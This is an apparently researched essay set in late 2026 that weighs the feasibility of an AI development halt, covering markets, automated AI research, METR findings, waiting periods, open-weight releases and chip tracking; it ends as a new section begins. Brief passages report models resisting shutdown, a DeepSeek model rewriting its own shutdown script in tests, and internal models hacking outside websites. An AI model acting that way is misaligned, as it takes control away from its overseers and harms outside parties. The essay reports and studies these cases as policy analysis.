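Anthropic's shares rose by 15.86 per cent that day, and semiconductor shares rose too. But *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) suggests that some buyers were looking for a bargain, because the shares had dropped below their offer price the week before. The shares had also gained on the previous trading day, before the announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, but such a short delay by one company is a mild form of pacing and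 leaves nearly all of its expected growth intact.

Share prices fell much further between these two announcements, mostly for other reasons. Nvidia lost 47.5 per cent of its value from 6 October to 20 November, and the S&P 500 lost 11.6 per cent (Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026)). Bomey attributes this to doubts about whether AI spending could last, tighter credit, a scandal over which Huang lost his job, and votes for data centre moratoriums in the midterm elections. When Huang returned, Nvidia rose 31 per cent in a day (B.T.'s *Nvidia- og Anthropic-aktier dykker onsdag* (2026)), about nine times as much as it had fallen after AI industry leaders called for a slowdown.

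The fall in share prices had not obviously reduced investment by the end of October. American imports of capital goods, which include computers, rose that month. Investment usually responds to share prices with a delay, so the effect may appear later.

### Too important to stop, or too fragile to restart?

People draw opposite conclusions from the size of the boom. Some expect governments to protect it almost regardless of the consequences. Politicians like to take credit for growth, and Trump cited the third-quarter figures when he told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well" (Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). People would blame a president who stopped the spending for the resulting losses, and few would notice if the halt had prevented a disaster.

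The politics may favour the AI industry less than this suggests. Little of the growth has reached most households' wages, and many households face higher mortgage rates. Bomey says voters "overwhelmingly backed" the data centre moratoriums in November, despite the construction jobs at stake. A government has less to fear from ending the boom if people do not feel they benefit from it.

Opponents of a halt don't always give the economy as their main reason. Amodei still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). His stated reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. These reasons would still apply if AI spending fell by half.

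Others think the boom is so fragile that even a temporary pause would end it. Wolajacy (2026) makes this argument against pausing in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. Wolajacy says two basic forces drive AI forward, Moore's law (the long-run tendency of chips to get better and cheaper) and the rapid growth of investment. According to wolajacy, investment depends on momentum, and investors scare easily, as they did during the Huang scandal. Lost momentum would be hard to regain, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a collapse in funding for AI research like those of the 1970s and late 1980s. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so considers a pause too dangerous to try.

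The November sell-off supports the claim that investors take fright easily, but their confidence can also return quickly. Shares fell in early 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which made people doubt that AI needed so much spending. According to Reuters, the fall was short-lived. AI companies also have far more paying customers than before the earlier AI winters, and after a pause they would still have their data centres and could rehire many of their staff. Better algorithms would also help them recover, though algorithmic progress would slow if a halt restricted that research.

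A long halt would be harder to recover from. Researchers would move to other fields, and investors would demand higher returns because governments had shown that they could shut the industry down. A slow restart would be a serious risk for someone who wants a six-month pause, but an advantage for someone who wants to stop superintelligence for decades.

If wolajacy is right, a halt may also be easier to start than most people suppose, because frightened investors would stop some AI development by withdrawing their money. The government could not rely on investors alone, since Google and Chinese companies could carry on.

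Baker calls the AI boom a bubble and warns that the American economy is vulnerable to its collapse. If the boom is going to collapse anyway, some of the losses from a halt would have happened later without one. A halt after a crash would also cost less, because much of the spending it would end would already have stopped.

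## Does AI that does AI research close the window for a halt?

AI now helps drive its own progress, along with the chips and investment that Wolajacy named. Progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to design, test and improve AI systems. If each generation speeds up the building of the next, the loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI companies have automated parts of their research for years, using models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person taking part in the work or understanding it. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls this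 "full RSI" and says that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

### How it could defeat a halt

Governments negotiate slowly, and faster research leaves them less time. Suppose a government needs 16 months to negotiate a halt and secure the large chip clusters, and the AI it wants to prevent is four years away. It has 32 months to decide whether to act. If AI doubles the speed of research, the four years become two, and the government has eight months to decide.

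Better algorithms could also offset limits on chips by letting each permitted training run achieve more. If algorithms improved at twice the historical rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ after a little over two years instead of four.

A model that can do research might be dangerous even without further training. If it could invent better training methods just by running, a halt would have to restrict inference as well as training.

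### What could happen during 18 months of talks

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

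Suppose governments take 18 months to negotiate a halt, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. Horizons would double 18/3.6 = 5 times, growing by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. A horizon of 27 hours would become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A treaty written for the models that existed when the talks began might permit things that had since become dangerous.

A 32-fold increase in task length does not mean a 32-fold increase in danger, and nobody knows which time horizon would be too long. The trend could also speed up or slow down. If AI sped up research enough to cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, task length would double ten times during the same talks, a 1,024-fold increase. If progress slowed, negotiators would have more time than in the example.

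The example also assumes that companies keep improving their models throughout the talks. Lifland and other members of the AI Futures Project would rather have the United States pause AI research before negotiating, to buy time and show China that it is serious. But 18 months is longer than the American lead, so China would probably overtake the United States unless it slowed down before the talks ended.

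### How much AI speeds up research now

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published figures on how the company's own work had changed. Its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. One engineer had not written any code in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

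These figures show that AI now writes most of the code. They are much weaker evidence that AI does the research, because more code does not necessarily make for better models, and people may still decide what code to write and whether the result is any good. Favaro and Clark did not claim that the loop had closed. They thought it might happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for, and called for a way to pause AI worldwide that countries could verify.

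Anthropic has also surveyed staff about how they use its models, and relied on the answers in a risk report in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed that report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, but people's own estimates of their speedup are still weak evidence.

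Better evidence comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which implies that without AI's help the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

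The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the same index give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster.

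METR did not find a loop that runs by itself. AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's safety policy has its own marker for this kind of acceleration, a threshold the company crosses when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR separately judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed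 that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The threshold can be measured, unlike most proposed markers. But Anthropic wrote it for its own safety policy, and a company can still obey an order to stop after doubling the speed at which it improves its models.

### Can AI decide what to try?

Researchers need to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions, an ability often called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two parts on eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing data for pre-training a language model. The 24 human experts and the models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI programmer ran the experiments. Each attempt could use a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two experts tried each task, and the paper compared the models with the best expert attempt.

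The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score, the model would need about 17. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

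This kind of efficiency would make a halt that relies on limiting chips less effective than intended, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments can make do with a chip half as fast.

But the models' final scores have improved much more slowly than their efficiency. Relative to the experts, final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also picked tasks with quick feedback and clear scores and supplied each problem, so a model could do well on TasteVal and still be bad at deciding what is worth studying.

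In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on less tidy work, giving them 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a further round in November 2026, which Hong describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

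Epoch AI's staff study AI rather than build it, so their jobs are only a rough guide to work in a frontier laboratory. But METR found a similar weakness in work closer to its own field. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

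Judgement may improve more slowly than programming because it is harder to train. A developer can reward a model automatically when its code works, but good research ideas are difficult to score. Anthropic built a test from pairs of proposals for safety research and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77 per cent of the time. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

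At the end of 2026, AI speeds up AI research considerably, but people still supply much of the judgement. A halt that bound those people would therefore slow the research, at least until models can choose research directions as well as they write code.

### Would the loop run away?

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to ask how much AI must already be helping individual researchers. A model's abilities depend on both its training compute and its algorithms. If overall progress has doubled while compute has grown at its usual rate, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, which gives

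speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour).

Labour must therefore have sped up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements are made first and later ones take more work. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, though Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

The same formula shows how experiments slow the loop. If AI made researchers 100 times as fast instead of ten times, algorithms would improve only about three times as fast as they do now.

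Economists and AI researchers use a number, *r*, to describe whether progress in AI would accelerate once AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI.

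In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | If one doubling takes six months, the next two take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.1 and 8.5 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 and 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 and 4.8 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 4.3 and 3.1 months |

Even the lower published estimate implies acceleration, but the model assumes that AI does all of the research and that a chip shortage never slows it. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and AI couldn't do the rest at the same time, even infinitely fast AI would make the whole process only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates progress that lets AI do more research with the same chips from progress that reduces the share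 of tasks only humans can do. Without enough of the second kind, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research, however much AI labour is available.

Progress over the past year has been faster than some experts expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of the year. If governments began preparing a halt in December 2026 and needed 16 months, they would finish in April 2028, when the research could already be almost fully automated. To halt before then, they would have to prepare faster or slow the research first.

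### Do AI researchers need more chips?

The main argument against a runaway loop is that AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Suppose a new training method works on a small model. If testing it on a large model requires training one, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same data centres. But if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones, AI researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they already have.

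*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. The result depended entirely on whether the calculation accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. In the baseline version, which did not, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could largely make up for scarce chips. In the version that did, they were strong complements, and extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* agrees that a runaway loop in software looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but adds that nobody knows whether they have to.

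METR's work at Anthropic offers a little evidence that chips do not yet tightly limit the pace of AI research. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so Anthropic got more progress from roughly the usual growth in chips. But Anthropic redacted the details of possible bottlenecks, and chips might still prevent research from going ten times as fast even if they allow it to go twice as fast.

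How a halt should be designed depends on this dispute. If discoveries require huge experiments, a ban on large training runs would also deprive automated research of the compute it needs. If small experiments are enough, compute limits will miss much of the research. A TasteVal attempt uses at most 40 hours on one H100. If 16 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in a week, one H100 performs about 1.5×10²⁰ FLOP in 40 hours. That is 1.5 per cent of the level below which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires no approval or monitoring, so the treaty would have to rely on its restrictions on research to cover such work.

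### Policing what models are used for

Scher and colleagues allowed most inference because they assumed that running the models of August 2025 would not speed up research much. METR's findings suggest that this assumption is no longer safe for the best models. A halt designed today would probably have to forbid companies from using their models to improve AI, while letting customers use them for other work.

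Companies could do this by training models to refuse requests to design better language models. They already block many requests about hacking. The line would be hard to draw, because the code for training a permitted medical model can look much like the code for training a forbidden one. Some users would also disguise their requests.

A halt would be easier to enforce because AI speeds up research most when a company runs a very large number of copies at once, which takes a large data centre. The draft treaty would already put large data centres under inspection. Inspectors would have to check what the biggest users use their computing power for, not just whether they are training a model. Companies would object to exposing trade secrets, and customers would object to losing privacy. A small group running a downloaded model on its own chips could escape notice, but it could do far less research.

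Automated research may also be easier to interrupt than human research. When a government closes a laboratory, its researchers keep their knowledge, and some will find work in another country. AI systems can do research only while their chips are running. If Cotra is right that AI makes Anthropic's staff about ten times as productive, an order to stop using AI for research would remove nine-tenths of the company's research labour in a day, without layoffs. Progress might then be slower than it was before AI was used for research, because the easier improvements have already been made. Unlike the publication of model weights, this acceleration can be reversed as long as the companies obey.

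This advantage depends on the models staying in known data centres and under their owners' control. Someone could copy a model's weights to another country before an order took effect. A model might also resist being shut down, and companies cannot always control their models, as when internal models hacked other organisations' websites in July 2026. A laboratory with few human staff would have fewer people who could report a violation.

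### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei still opposes a pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a rule that would slow the loop of AI improving AI without stopping it. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The wait is one of the limits on the pace of progress that Amodei recommends writing into law, along with requirements for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies.

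Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment, and Amodei has said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Two groups have estimated how much such waits would delay advanced AI, and one also looked at Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training. Lifland estimated the delay to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

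| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work | Lifland |
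| One six-week delay to pre-training | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

Both groups used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Lifland's figures are also the middle of a wide range, and are based on the assumption that a company would apply the wait to every small improvement.

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. The six-week delay to pre-training has even less effect because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the later run starts from a better design and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model used for these estimates slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay.

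In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety research "an extra year or two." Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, or about two days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a year's delay would take a wait of roughly six months, or longer if each extra day of waiting keeps adding less delay.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is harsher about the 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once the loop takes off, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

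Short delays could still be useful if they come at the right time. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling advanced AI from the weak models available, but that current models provide plenty of evidence. Safety researchers might therefore learn more from a few months with a nearly dangerous model than from a year with a primitive one. Lifland calls the 60-to-90-day wait a good first step and values Anthropic's experiment partly as practice.

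Any such wait can be enforced only if someone outside the company knows which models it uses for which jobs. Evaluators who work inside the company could find out, but so far they depend on its cooperation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment. A legal speed limit would give officials a reason to insist on such access. They would need much the same access to keep existing models from doing AI research during a halt, so the inspections might be more useful than the few months of delay.

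## What can a halt still stop once model weights are public?

A halt is aimed at the next AI models, and downloading an existing one doesn't provide most of what it takes to build them. A halt can therefore still serve a purpose after powerful models have been released with open weights, though some people conclude that it is pointless because no government could get those models back. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, anyone can download, run and alter it. Evaluators inside an AI company can check how the company uses its own models, but they can do nothing about models with open weights.

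### Why nobody can recall a release

Weights are numbers in computer files, so a copy works exactly as well as the original. The most capable open-weight model in December 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On its Kimi website, Moonshot calls it a "3T-class" model, which means it has about three trillion parameters. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes. They fit on one portable drive, and a home connection of one gigabit per second could download them in under three and a half hours.

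Moonshot published the weights in early November on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot could delete the page, but nobody tracks who has the files or has passed them on.

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can block a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. It gives up these options permanently when it publishes the weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The download also leaves out the filters that companies run alongside a model. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching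 Open-Source AI* (2026).

### What a download leaves out

Releasing a model's weights makes its abilities permanently available, but it doesn't give anyone the chips, staff or data to build a much better model. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can run and adjust it, but they would have to repeat much of Moonshot's work to train a larger successor.

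Governments can still stop larger training runs and further releases. They can also limit how widely people use a model that is already public, because many users pay a hosting company to run it in a data centre instead of downloading it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the same coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth, so businesses have a reason to pay for hosting. If governments banned hosting, only people with enough chips of their own could run such models.

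Holding one of the largest models, at 1.5 terabytes, takes at least 19 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. This limit would be only a partial barrier, since some chips have more memory for the same computing power, and a patient user can run a model slowly from ordinary computer memory.

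Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. But each was a new model that somebody had to train, so a halt could slow the spread of such models if it covered fairly small training runs.

### How far behind are open models in December 2026?

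*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

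The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General index, Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
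| General index, Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open models | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models probably lag by more than three months in the abilities that most worry supporters of a halt, since *How far behind are open models?* also found a wider gap on private tests.

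The lag has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's method, it was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla estimated in September that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But METR has since estimated the doubling time for AI models generally at 3.6 months, so open models may no longer be catching up.

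Most of the strongest open models come from China, where Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their weights. American companies release some too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December 2026. Other companies have become more selective about which weights they publish. Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own servers in April 2026, and Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way.

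If a halt began today, the public would keep open-weight models several months behind the best commercial ones. The more capable models would stay inside a few companies, provided that none of them published its weights and nobody stole them. A treaty that limited only training would still let a company publish a model it had already built, so a halt also needs a rule about releases.

### Models above the compute limit

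The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and many models with public weights were trained with several times that. Epoch AI estimates about 4×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, 4.9×10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b and 5.8×10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has no estimate for the newest open models, which probably took more.

A limit on training compute can still be useful when it is lower than the compute used to train models people can already download. Stopping somebody from training a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would achieve little, but a developer using the methods of late 2026 could train a much better model with the same 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and the limit would prevent that. Historically, the compute needed for a given result has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, a developer who stays within the limit can match a model trained with four times as much compute about 15 months later. A run of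 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore probably match DeepSeek-R1 already, but this would not add to what the public has.

Kimi K2.5 also shows how much less compute a follower may need. It scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the compute to train, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Followers could therefore reach the same level while staying well under a limit set just below the size of the leaders' training runs.

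### What people can still do with old weights

People can train a public model further. DeepSeek made R1, which works through problems step by step, by further training its earlier model V3. By published estimates, this took several times the 10²³ FLOP that the draft treaty would allow for post-training, so the treaty would have prohibited it, at least with the methods used at the time.

Smaller changes would be much harder to police. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about ten weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, so a small group could do a lot of further training on chips it was allowed to keep. Much of this would be harmless, such as adapting a model to a hospital's records. Officials would have to concentrate on the larger runs and accept missing some of the smaller ones.

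The number of copies also matters, because 10,000 copies of a model that can find security flaws could search a whole country's software, far more than one copy could. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for a closed model of similar ability to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Prices this low do little to limit attacks, but running many copies still takes many chips, which a government can regulate even if it cannot recall the weights.

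New methods could also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, for example by giving it better tools or more time on a problem. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. Extra running time has limits, though. In the simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

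Scher and colleagues worry about a sudden advance of this kind. If algorithms improved steadily, governments could see the treaty becoming unstable and tighten it. A discovery that made much better use of inference or further training might come with little warning, and it would improve every copy of every suitable model at once. It could also spread as easily as the weights. This is one reason the draft treaty restricts some research as well as training.

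### Which release would make a halt fail?

"Powerful models are freely downloadable" has been true for years by one standard or another, so the marker needs to specify how capable a model must be. That threshold should depend on what the halt is meant to prevent. If supporters want to stop AI that could escape human control, a public model that cannot do so gives everyone at least its level of capability. It may cause serious harm, including cyberattacks, but governments can still stop companies from building something much more capable.

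A release would damage a halt far more if running the model were enough to cause a catastrophe. Limits on training would then come too late, and governments would have to control inference wherever there were enough chips to run it, for as long as the model remained dangerous.

A model that could automate AI research would cause a different problem. The draft treaty relies partly on watching the small number of people who can improve frontier models, and that would no longer be enough if anyone could download a model that does their work. A government outside the treaty with plenty of chips but few experts could suddenly make progress.

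Having few chips would limit what small groups could gain from public weights. A hidden group with 16 H100s has 1/6,250 of the computing power of a company with 100,000. It could not match the company's pace of research, although many such groups might share their results. A halt could therefore continue after the release, but it would depend almost entirely on controlling chips and would probably need a lower cap on the size of unmonitored clusters.

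No public evidence shows that anyone has released such a model. Even Anthropic's systems needed people for the most important research when METR studied them. Still, open models may be close. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about as well on Raschka's index as Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 during METR's stay at the company, when AI was already speeding up research there considerably. But the index may overstate the open model's ability, and Anthropic's staff may have been using better models than the public could buy.

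In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, Claude does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. If open models followed three to eight months later, a comparable system would become available for anyone to download between the spring and late summer of 2028. That date is speculative, but it gives governments a rough deadline for deciding who may publish such a model. Inspectors can shut down a forbidden training run after they discover it, but they can't undo a release, so controls on releases have to work beforehand. A single developer could defeat these controls by publishing one model.

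### Are China and the United States restricting releases?

Chinese leaders want AI models to be open, but they also want control over them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and sharing in AI and "security and controllability". Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

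In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. The controls would cover the transfer of a model abroad but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The government aims to protect Chinese technology and national security, and it has not proposed a halt. But a registration process would give officials a chance to stop a dangerous release.

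Some Chinese developers have added precautions of their own. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before it published the weights, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which it approves open releases separately from its online services. It will test models without the filters that protect those services, for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers:

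| Tier | Ability in a given area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The model passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, strict precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

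This is stricter than publishing every model as soon as it is ready, but DeepSeek still intends to release its weights. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The tiers also depend on what other developers have done, so if a competitor published a more dangerous model, DeepSeek could release one just below that level under the lightest conditions.

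American policy has moved less towards controlling open models. Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In August, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Supporters of open releases say open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says similar systems could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. A government could leave today's open models in use and still require approval for more capable ones, so this disagreement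 has limited bearing on a halt.

For now, an American company could publish a model stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro without going through the federal review. DeepSeek's releases would then be compared with that stronger model, so DeepSeek could publish more capable models with less scrutiny.

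## Can a halt still be checked by tracking chips?

Rules on releases apply to companies that governments already know about. A halt would also have to catch anyone who trained a forbidden model in secret, and most proposals would do this by tracking AI chips. Chips are easier to track than algorithms, which people can memorize, because a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips made in very few factories. But chips may be spreading so widely that inspectors will soon be unable to rule out secret training.

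### Why governments would start with chips

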